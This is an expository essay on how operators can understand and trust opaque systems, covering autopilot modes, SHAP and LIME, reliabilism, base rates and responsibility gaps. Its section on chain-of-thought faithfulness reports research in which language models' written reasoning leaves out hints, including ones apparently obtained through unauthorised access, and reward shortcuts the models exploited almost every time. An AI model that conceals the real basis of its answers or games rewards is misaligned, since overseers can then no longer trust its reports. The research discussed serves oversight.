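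The pilot can put this autopilot into Hold Altitude, which keeps the aircraft level, or into either of two modes for climbing and descending. Change Level always heads for the altitude set on the pilot's dial. Vertical Speed climbs or descends at a chosen rate, and it has two states. If the altitude on the dial is ahead of the aircraft (above it in a climb or below it in a descent), the aircraft will stop there. If that altitude is behind the aircraft, it will keep climbing or descending without a limit. The display reads "Vertical Speed" in both states.

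As the aircraft approaches the altitude on the dial, the autopilot moves by itself into a further state, Capture, in which it levels off. Capture begins when

e + (r × |r|) / (2 × N × g) = 0

Here e is the distance still to go, r is its rate of change, g is the acceleration of gravity, and N is the acceleration of the levelling-off manoeuvre as a fraction of g. Suppose an aircraft is climbing towards 27,000 feet at 2,500 feet a minute, or about 42 feet a second. The distance is shrinking, so r is about −42. If N is 0.05, the equation holds when e is about 540 feet, and Capture begins at 26,460 feet.

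That starting altitude matters if the pilot turns the dial during Capture. If the new setting is ahead of 26,460 feet, the autopilot goes into the limited kind of Vertical Speed and still captures the new altitude. If the new setting is behind 26,460 feet, the autopilot goes into the unlimited kind.

For the pilot's model, Degani and colleagues used the manufacturer's training manuals. The manuals treat Vertical Speed as a single state, and turning the dial during Capture leads to it. Whether the aircraft will then level off depends, on the manuals' account, on whether the new setting lies ahead of or behind the aircraft itself. The altitude at which Capture began plays no part. Suppose the aircraft in the example has reached 26,600 feet when the pilot turns the dial:

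| New setting | What the manual predicts | What the autopilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 feet | Captures 28,000 feet | Captures 28,000 feet |
| 26,500 feet | Keeps climbing without a limit | Captures 26,500 feet |
| 24,000 feet | Keeps climbing without a limit | Keeps climbing without a limit |

Running the two descriptions together is a systematic way to find the mismatch in the middle row, which one could also find by trying altitudes until something odd happened. Each state of the combined machine is a pair: what the autopilot is doing, and what a pilot relying on the manual and the display believes it is doing. An event that the pilot can observe has the same label in both descriptions and changes both members of the pair. If the pilot's model groups several events together, they share one label. An event that appears neither on the display nor in the manual changes only the autopilot's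 member.

Every move the autopilot can make must have a counterpart in the pilot's model, and no pair may lead, under a single label, to outcomes that differ for the pilot's task. Here, that task is to know at every moment whether the aircraft will capture the altitude on the dial.

This autopilot breaks the latter condition. From the pair (Capture, Capture), the event "pilot turns the dial" can lead to (Vertical Speed with a limit, Vertical Speed) or to (Vertical Speed without a limit, Vertical Speed). The pilot's member of the pair is the same in both outcomes. Better training would not be enough to fix this, because even a pilot who knew the rule perfectly would need the altitude at which Capture began, and no display on board retains it. Degani and colleagues found one more case of this kind, which occurs when a pilot moves the vertical-speed wheel in a version of Hold Altitude.

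They also cite an incident that a pilot reported to NASA. The crew were climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in Capture when the first officer set 24,000 on the dial. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute, slowly enough that neither pilot noticed until it was at 28,500 feet and the controller asked for their altitude.

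This supports the analysis less than it seems to. The setting of 24,000 was below both the aircraft and the altitude at which Capture had begun, so the case belongs in the bottom row of the table, where the manual and the autopilot agree. If the crew had gone by the manual, they would have expected the climb to continue. Evidently they expected something else or were not thinking about it. The comparison can reveal a faulty manual or an inadequate display, but not what a busy crew has in mind.

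### How much of the mechanism an operator needs

The formal approach defines more exactly than hermeneutics how much an operator must understand. She needs a model and a display that let her tell apart any two situations that call for different actions, but she doesn't need to know the whole mechanism.

Degani and colleagues illustrate this with a toy machine that has three buttons and four states, one of them dangerous. One button never leads to the dangerous state, so the operator can always press it. Each of the others is safe in some states and unsafe in others. If the display shows only that the machine is in a safe state, she can't know what the next press will do. If it identifies every state, it gives her more detail than she can use. They show that, among the safe states, she needs to know only whether the machine is in the first or in one of the other two.

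On this standard, a machine can be entirely regular and still be unpredictable to the person in charge of it. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, applies the standard to the airliner model that crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019. Several automatic systems on the aircraft could move the horizontal stabilizer and push the nose down. Pulling back on the control column stopped the movement if the autopilot was causing it, but not if a system called MCAS was, because the designers had disabled the cut-off switch whenever MCAS was active. The designers could have predicted the outcome every time, but a pilot who did not know which system was at work could not know whether pulling back would help.

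Rushby wrote down a simple model that a pilot might hold, in which altitude capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. He then had a program search for a sequence of events that would make the autopilot depart from this model. The program checked every possible sequence, which no simulator study could do. Three events are enough: the pilot arms the function, the aircraft comes near the altitude, and the pilot selects a different climb mode. But Rushby checked a simplified autopilot against a guess about pilots, and he says he has no idea whether his description matches the real aircraft. He was looking for surprises and does not claim that such a search can prove there are none.

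### Which records produced the 17

Nobody can draw a useful diagram of this kind for a risk model with hundreds of features, so researchers have tried the narrower task of estimating how much each feature contributed to one particular output. This is called feature attribution. The best-known methods are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

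Suppose that only two items matter to the caseworker's score, the mother's past reports and the aunt's history. She runs the tool on all four combinations and gets these invented scores:

| | Aunt left out | Aunt entered |
|---|---|---|
| Past reports left out | 6 | 8 |
| Past reports entered | 9 | 17 |

SHAP divides the 11 points between 6 and 17 by a rule from game theory. It adds the items one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. The past reports add 3 points if they come first (from 6 to 9) and 9 points if they come second (from 8 to 17), which averages 6. The aunt adds 2 points if she comes first and 8 if she comes second, which averages 5. The shares and the starting score add up to 17. (With a real model, SHAP usually fills in a missing item with values from other cases instead of leaving it blank.)

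LIME scores many slightly changed versions of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the real case. If all four versions count equally, the best fit also gives 6 points for the reports and 5 for the aunt, but it predicts 15.5 for this family instead of 17. If the version with both items missing is left out because it is least like the real family, the fit is perfect and gives 9 points for the reports and 8 for the aunt.

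Both pairs of numbers are correct. The 6 and 5 divide the credit for the score between the two items, while the 9 and 8 show how far the score would drop if the caseworker removed one item and kept the other. She probably wants the drops, but a chart on her screen may well show the shares of credit without labeling them.

An attribution can also be accurate without showing how the tool works. Another tool might start from 6 and add 6 points for the reports and 5 for the aunt, whatever else is in the file. SHAP would give the same list for both tools, but if the caseworker removed the aunt, this second tool would return 12 and the original would return 9. She cannot tell from the list alone whether the aunt matters on her own or mainly in combination with the mother's record.

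### Inside a neural network

Attribution relates inputs to outputs without examining what happens between them. Other researchers study the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as the model processes a text. They look for patterns in these lists that accompany something recognisable, then change a pattern and check whether the output changes as expected.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with one of the company's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the intermediate steps of its computation, they found a pattern that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence for the label "Texas" than the pattern's tendency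 to appear near Texan place names.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of patterns estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the textbook method but not the one the researchers had found inside the model.

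These results are partial. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they had traced only some of what the model computed. Later work has tested many more individual claims about what a model represents at a certain point. But as of 2026, nobody appears to have mapped all the states of a large language model that matter to the operator's task, as Degani and colleagues did for the autopilot.

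### What a language model writes about its own reasoning

A machine's output is hardest to interpret when it already looks like an explanation. Many current language models produce a long passage of step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a person thinking aloud, so the supervisor of an AI agent that deleted her file will naturally take it as the agent's reason for doing so. Researchers call such a passage faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer.

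Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its answer. They biased the prompt, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the bias.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself in the same year. They asked for an answer without reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, rephrased it, or replaced it with meaningless filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is missing or contains a serious mistake, the model probably didn't depend on it. The results varied a good deal across models and tasks. These tests can show that a passage influences the answer, but not that it includes everything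 else that did.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others were things a supervisor would want to know about, such as an answer the model had apparently obtained through unauthorised access. The researchers kept only the cases where the model gave the hinted answer with the hint but not without it, so the hint had very probably changed its answer. They then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

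The passages that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space was not the reason. The rates of acknowledgment were also lower on harder questions. Further training on demanding tasks raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where an unintended shortcut earned full marks. The models came to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, yet in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

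Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that an improper hint determined an agent's answer. She reads the agent's reasoning and finds no mention of one. Assume the reasoning mentions such hints 25% of the time when they determine the answer, and never when they play no part. Her estimate should then fall only to about 16%, even if she spent ten minutes reading.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several other studies, which give a more mixed picture. One comparison found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although it tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek R1 and found that its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a misleading hint creates a conflict that takes several sentences to resolve, while a helpful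 one just makes the puzzle easier. With rates this different, a single percentage for R1's faithfulness would mean very little.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned how far the Anthropic result extends in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When its researchers changed the hints so that a model had to work through several steps to use them, those steps nearly always appeared in the reasoning. This suggests that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it but has to write down a long calculation to do it. If so, a supervisor has more reason to trust the text about a complicated plan than about a small nudge, which is somewhat reassuring if she fears complicated plans most.

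Research on model internals supports a similar view. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and colleagues tried to read a model's eventual answer from its internal state while it was still writing. On easy questions they could often do so long before the text reached the answer, so the text written after that point was partly a performance. On difficult questions, the text matched the internal state more closely.

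A passage of reasoning can also be faithful in what it includes and still be of little use for oversight. *Lie to Me* reports that other researchers have separated faithfulness from monitorability because reasoning that appears faithful is hard to monitor if it omits key factors. Users may never see some of what the reasoning discloses, since they often see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the reasoning and the final answer diverge in models whose weights anyone can download.

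Supervisors may lose even this much access to a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, recommends monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods. It also warns that developers could lose the ability to do this by changing how they train and design their models. The warning deserves some weight because it comes partly from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build such models. It counts against any plan to supervise agents mainly by reading what they write.

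### Explanation as dialogue

A defender of the hermeneutic view could accept all these findings and reply that someone still has to interpret the explanation, and does so for a purpose. The explanatory camp's own work offers some support for this. Degani and colleagues had to specify the pilot's task before they could begin, and a different task would have needed a different model. SHAP and LIME can give different numbers for the same family because they are designed to answer different questions. A researcher also chose the name "Texas" for a pattern.

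In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that researchers have treated an explanation as an object that the user receives, when people increasingly get explanations in conversation. They compare a chart of the factors in a patient's risk of returning to hospital, with entries such as "prior admissions = +0.78", to a conversation in which the patient can ask what such an entry means. How well she understands the explanation depends on timing, tone and what came before.

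They make their case with scenarios, not an experiment. In one, a health app advises Margaret, who is 72, to discuss something with her doctor. She asks what she said that caused concern. The app replies with accurate figures: her average blood pressure, the number of days on which she reported fatigue, and a score for how regularly she takes her medicine. She reads the reply twice and doesn't raise it at her next appointment. In another, a student called Kimi struggles with an algebra problem because she misreads which term to isolate first. A tutoring program gives her the same explanation three times, word for word, where a human tutor would have tried something else.

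Margaret and Kimi both have true explanations that they can't use, and it is hard to see how a more faithful account of the mechanism would help either of them. But Mathur and Desai also describe a case that favours the explanatory view. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination full of parks, and it replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. This is the sort of answer Margaret should have had, and it satisfies David. But he cannot tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to justify it afterwards. Conversation may make this worse, because an answer that refers to what he said earlier sounds as though it must be true.

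David could find out by asking again without mentioning the child, in several new conversations because these systems can give different answers to the same question. If he gets the same parks every time, mentioning the child probably made no difference, whatever the assistant told him. The caseworker ran the same kind of test when she removed the aunt, and Chen and colleagues did so on a large scale when they removed their hints. The result of such a test does not depend on how persuasive the explanation is or on what the person asking hopes to hear.

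So the two views conflict less than they first appear to. A person's purpose determines which question about the system is worth asking, but the answer depends on how the system works. The caseworker may know that the aunt's history accounts for 8 points and still not know whether the aunt is a danger to the children. But if the caseworker believes that the score reflects only the mother's record, she is mistaken, whatever her purpose.

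A harder problem for the explanatory view is who should carry out the tests. A pilot can't fly the same climb again with the dial in a different position, and most operators can't alter a model's internal numbers. The caseworker can rerun her tool a few times, but with several hundred features in the data, she won't have time to try most of the combinations. The county could have specialists run the tests in advance and give her the results. She would then be relying on an explanation she had not tested herself, and she would need some reason to trust the specialists.

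## The reliability view: a tested record can replace understanding

If the caseworker has to rely on specialists anyway, they could skip the explanation and check how often scores like hers have been right. According to the reliability view, a good enough record would justify her in acting on the 17, even if nobody knew how the model produced it.

Defenders of the reliability view often take their examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, complains that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. He also thinks that plausible explanations have done much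 harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that this was false. A doctor's own judgment can also be as opaque as a neural network. When she adjusts a treatment for a patient who differs from the people in the trials, it may not be clear what she is basing the decision on, or whether an equally qualified colleague would do the same.

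On this view, choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it leads to more deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that such a choice is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. Their preference should be taken into account because an accurate tool helps no one if doctors ignore it, but this does not show that the preference is sound.

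Predicting pneumonia deaths is a harder case for the reliability view. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as at lower risk than average. This was true of the patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could wait would have put asthmatics in danger. London answers that the network correctly predicted deaths under the usual care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needs care most. Regulators should therefore approve such a system only for the task it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. By the same standard, a good record of predicting removals would not justify the caseworker treating the 17 as a measure of harm.

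This seems right but incomplete. No test of accuracy on past patients would have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics did die less often. Someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognize that the lower death rate reflected the care those patients received.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a philosophical version of this view for computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. They hold that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. They accept that nobody can check all the steps of a simulation, as a sceptic could argue from Humphreys's definition of opacity, but they deny that a person must be able to check the steps to be justified in believing the result.

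They take this from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. On Goldman's theory the process only has to be reliable, and the person need not know that it is. Durán and Formanek ask for more. A researcher who thinks a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and they accept reasons of four kinds:

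- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and look for results that all of them share. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill.
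- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and decide what range of results is believable.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own and the mathematical methods stronger, but they offer no way to measure the strength of either. They also concede that whatever justifies trust in a simulation needs its own justification, and that they can't say where this chain ends.

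Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and argues that accuracy is not enough. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. Durán puts its accuracy at about 95%, but holds that its output does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, because what counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network does not reflect. So besides technical performance, he requires that a system implement sound scientific concepts and theories, and that the relevant communities test it, replicate its results and debate it.

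These requirements exclude the face classifier, but at some cost to the view. If the network really kept its accuracy on new faces, a strict reliabilist would have little to object to. By demanding a connection to what we know about crime, Durán brings back part of the understanding that the record was supposed to replace. (He also doubts that the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set of photos, which is perhaps the better objection.)

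### Rare disasters and inexperienced users

Humphreys favoured a form of reliabilism, but he saw a problem with serious errors that are too rare to affect a system's record. Suppose a program identifies suspects correctly almost every time and then places an innocent man at the scene of a murder. Humphreys thought one such error could be enough to stop calling the program reliable.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that whether a serious error counts against a program's reliability depends on whether the error was random. He proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is very probably systematic and needs a diagnosis. If it does not, the user may just have had bad luck, and the program can still be considered reliable. This test works for a temporary hardware fault. It is less helpful for a learned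 model with fixed weights, because many such models always return the same output for the same input, so all their errors would count as systematic.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability belongs to the person and the system together, because the belief that matters is the person's. They mean this as a repair to the reliability view, but it seems a more damaging criticism. Their example is a rescue robot that helps police officers search places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. When the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but its developers designed the map for solid sources. An officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a laboratory where the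 contamination isn't solid. If Schmidt and Blatt are right, a record compiled with developers at the screen is rather weak evidence of how the robot will do with the police.

On the reliability view, a system also needs a better record when more is at stake, so no single error rate makes a system reliable for every purpose. Most operators can't assess a record themselves, so they need independent certifiers, who must know the main design choices and the problems the developers expect. Some explanation is therefore still needed here too, but by the certifier rather than the officer.

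### The same alert in two clinics

Even an excellent record does not settle what an operator should do with a particular output. Imagine a program that marks scans for signs of a disease. It catches 90% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. One radiologist uses it in a screening clinic, where 1% of people have the disease. Another uses it in a referral clinic, where doctors send patients with symptoms and 10% have it. Each clinic scans 10,000 people:

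| | Screening clinic | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts (90% of them) | 90 | 900 |
| False alerts (5% of the others) | 495 | 450 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 90 / 585 = 15% | 900 / 1,350 = 67% |
| Missed cases among people without an alert | 10 in 9,415 | 100 in 8,650 |

In general, if a share b of the people have the disease, an alert is right with probability

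0.9b / (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b))

In the screening clinic, then, the radiologist should treat an alert as a reason for another test. The alert alone doesn't justify telling the patient that she is probably ill, let alone operating. If the second test is as good as the program and makes its mistakes independently, a second positive result raises the chance of disease to about 77%. Running the same program again isn't an independent test, because it would probably repeat its mistake.

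In the referral clinic, two alerts in three are right, so the radiologist has good reason to arrange a biopsy at once. She also has more reason than her colleague at the screening clinic to recheck the scans the program passed, since about one in 87 of those patients is ill, compared with one in 942 there.

The usual summary of a record conceals all this. The program classifies about 95% of people correctly in both clinics. (In the screening clinic, a program that never raised an alert would classify 99% of people correctly.)

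### Choosing the comparison class

The table assumes that each radiologist knows which group her patient belongs to. But a patient belongs to many groups at once, such as the clinic's patients, women over sixty, smokers, and people scanned on the older of two machines. The share of people who are ill differs between these groups, and the program's error rate may too. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that nobody can say how reliable a process is without a method for choosing which cases to measure it on.

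The narrowest group that fits the patient is a natural choice, but it also contains the fewest cases. If the program was right about 9 of the 12 earlier patients who closely resembled this one, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly lie between about 43% and 95%. A record of 9,000 right out of 12,000 would establish the rate to within a percentage point, but most of those patients would be much less like her.

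People often choose the reference class without noticing. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments to cancer doctors in the United States, reportedly with success, though Durán notes reports that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a speed too large for the space reserved for it. Engineers had reused that part of the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. A group can also change while its name stays the same. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) recounts how COVID changed people's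 lives in ways that made algorithms malfunction.

### What an operator must know to set an output aside

Suppose an operator suspects that the case in front of her is one of the exceptions. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) give the clearest account of what would entitle her to override the system. They start from the fact that users often can't check an output independently. Understanding the mechanism doesn't necessarily help. A user can completely understand a system that decides by flipping a coin and still have no idea whether its answer is correct.

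She needs information that lowers her confidence in the output, which epistemologists call a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false, while an undercutting defeater is evidence that the output is unreliable in this case, whether or not it is true.

Rebutting and undercutting defeaters can both be put into numbers. In the referral clinic, the odds of disease after an alert are 2 to 1, or about 67%. Suppose the radiologist learns that a different test came back clear, and that healthy people get this result ten times as often as ill people do. If the two tests err independently, this rebutting defeater lowers the odds to 1 to 5, or about 17%. Suppose instead she learns that the scan came from the older machine, on whose images the program wrongly flags 30% of healthy people. An alert is then only three times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one, rather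 than eighteen times, and the chance of disease is 25%. This undercutting defeater weakens the alert as evidence of disease, but it is not itself evidence that the patient is healthy.

In neither case does she need to know how the program works. But she does need to know something that its output doesn't already take into account. A caseworker who disregards a 17 because the last investigation found nothing may be counting the same fact twice, if the model has already used it. A strict reliabilist would add that overrides have a record too. If the cases she closes against the tool's advice turn out worse than the ones where she follows it, she should trust her defeaters less. (The measured performance of people who override systems is a separate matter, as are their legal duties.)

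### People or automatic checks

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's example of a good override is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983. A warning system reported five American missiles with its highest level of certainty. Ground radar showed none, but it would not have detected missiles in the first few minutes. Petrov used five of the twenty-five minutes he had, then reported a malfunction, partly because he distrusted the system and partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

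Petrov's case strongly supports a hermeneutic critic. He asked what the report would mean if it were true, and it made no sense as something people would do. The critic would say that radiologists must also interpret their situation, because an identical mark on an identical scan means "probably nothing" in one clinic and "probably ill" in the other. If the referral clinic starts admitting people who have merely read a health leaflet, the share of ill patients falls. A radiologist who notices how well everyone in the waiting room looks will begin to read the alerts differently, possibly months before anyone revises the statistics.

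The reliabilist can reply that a simple counter would detect the change too. The program flags 13.5% of scans when 10% of patients are ill, and just under 6% when 1% are. In a clinic that scans 500 people a week, weekly alerts would drop from about 68 to 29, and software could report this within a week or two. But the counter would not reveal the cause, so someone would have to investigate. Fewer alerts could also mean that a new scanner was making the program miss the disease, in which case the radiologist ought to trust a clear scan less, not more.

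Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that designers list the ways an output can be wrong and build in a warning for each, as engineers already do for mechanical failures. Some of this is fairly easy to automate. Software can estimate how uncertain an output is, detect that a case looks unlike the training data, or check for bias by changing an applicant's gender to see whether the output changes. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite evidence that people decide better when warned about uncertainty or unfamiliar cases. But without instructions, lay users seem to rely on an algorithm more when conditions have changed, which weakens the critic's case.

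Other failures are much harder to detect automatically. If a tool that estimates people's chances of finding work records only school degrees, it will underrate a woman who taught herself to program. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp doubt that officials will easily spot this, and propose letting the people affected supply the missing information. They know of no readily available tool for detecting that a model relies on a meaningless correlation, as the face classifier did. Designers have to consult the science before they build such a model.

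A case can be unfamiliar in two ways. Its recorded values may be unusual, and software can compare these with thousands of past cases more thoroughly than any person can. The values may also all be ordinary while the fact that matters is missing from the data, such as an aunt next door who looks after the children at night. Comparing records won't reveal the aunt, but a caseworker who reads the teacher's report might learn about her.

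So the dispute is largely empirical, about whether operators or automatic checks are better at detecting cases that the record doesn't cover. A fair test would mix both kinds of unfamiliar case into a stream of ordinary ones with known outcomes. Operators alone, software alone and operators with software would each flag the cases where the output seemed unreliable. Each would have to flag the same number, since flagging everything would catch every exception. If the software caught nearly all of both kinds, operators would have little need to interpret the output when deciding whether to override it. If operators caught many cases of the second kind that the software missed, the reliability view would still need people who can interpret the output. The test would be unavoidably biased, because its designers could include only the kinds of exception they had thought of, and automatic checks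 have the same limitation.

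## Responsibility as control: what the operator must be able to understand

Operators and automatic checks will both miss some of a system's errors. When they do, and someone is hurt, people want to know who is responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody may be responsible if the machine was still learning while in use.

He thought that the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and anyone who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the result. We blame a man who burns his house down with a candle, but if the candle explodes we blame the manufacturer, because no one expects a candle to explode.

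A lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower does not come with such a manual. In one of Matthias's examples, it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible. But it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The argument runs roughly as follows:

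1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it. That means she knows the relevant facts and can choose between suitable alternatives in the light of them.
2. Some machines change their own rules during use, by trial and error.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do in a particular situation. Often they can't supervise it either, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
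4. So neither has enough control over what it does.
5. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.

Matthias also thought that we can't do without these machines, since simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control or medical diagnosis. So we have to find a way to deal with the gap.

The weak point is the step from 3 to 4. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't predict how it will land, but she can't blame the coin, because she chose a method she knew to be random. A surgeon who operates at a known 3% risk of death is also responsible for the decision to operate, though she can't tell which patients will die. Matthias considers such a reply in a footnote and rejects it. He says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible.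 But we hold surgeons responsible for their decisions without requiring a guarantee. He also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, which is most of what the executive would want to establish.

A gap remains where the people who chose to use the machine had no decent estimate of the risk, or where each reasonably thought someone else was managing it. This can happen with a machine that never learns after it leaves the factory, or with a risk model whose weights stay fixed for years.

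### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted to preserve what they called meaningful human control, which requires people to control a system in a way that supports their moral responsibility for what it does. The phrase was popular with diplomats, probably partly because nobody had defined it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

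Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of ordinary responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone lying injured in the street, recognise that he ought to help, and still be unable to leave his house. We excuse him because the process that keeps him indoors doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines, which gives them two conditions.

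**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. We can test for it by asking how the system would have behaved if the circumstances had been different. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without fail, but most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and it had learned to rely on the snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf, so it wasn't tracking wolves, however good its score.

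The reasons need not be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules a legislature has made and some of the unwritten courtesies of the road, but not an individual driver's personal interpretation of a red light.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that other people may rightly react to her, for example with blame, because of those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver is in no state to control the car when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to start drinking when he knew he would drive home.

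Both conditions can hold when something terrible happens. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway because it will win her the battle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this weapon as under meaningful human control, since it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she knows what she is doing. The conditions ensure that somebody could have prevented the harm, but not that they wanted to.

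### A man with a warning triangle

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, a capability the manufacturer's advertisements emphasise. The driver may take her hands off the wheel, but she has to supervise constantly and take over when the car signals her to with an on-screen message and a loud noise. The car doesn't monitor whether she is paying attention. It recognises objects and predicts their behaviour using models trained on data from test drives on public roads.

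The following scenario is invented. This car is doing 100 km/h on a main road. A lorry has broken down on the hard shoulder, and its driver is walking along the edge of the lane with a warning triangle. In the test drives, nearly everyone at the side of a road stayed there, so the car predicts that he will too. He steps into the car's path, and the alarm sounds two seconds before the car would hit him.

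The car covers 56 metres in two seconds. Even if the driver reacts in a second and a half, which is quick for someone who has been watching the scenery, and then brakes hard, she needs about 97 metres to stop. She might swerve instead if the next lane is empty.

The car fails the tracking condition here. The relevant reason is that one shouldn't run people over, so the car should have slowed for a man who might step out but not for a signpost of the same height, and it treated them alike. It may still track the speed limit and the lane markings, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system tracks reasons in general. The remedy doesn't have to involve the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that one can also change the surroundings, for instance by giving automated cars their own lanes so that they never meet pedestrians.

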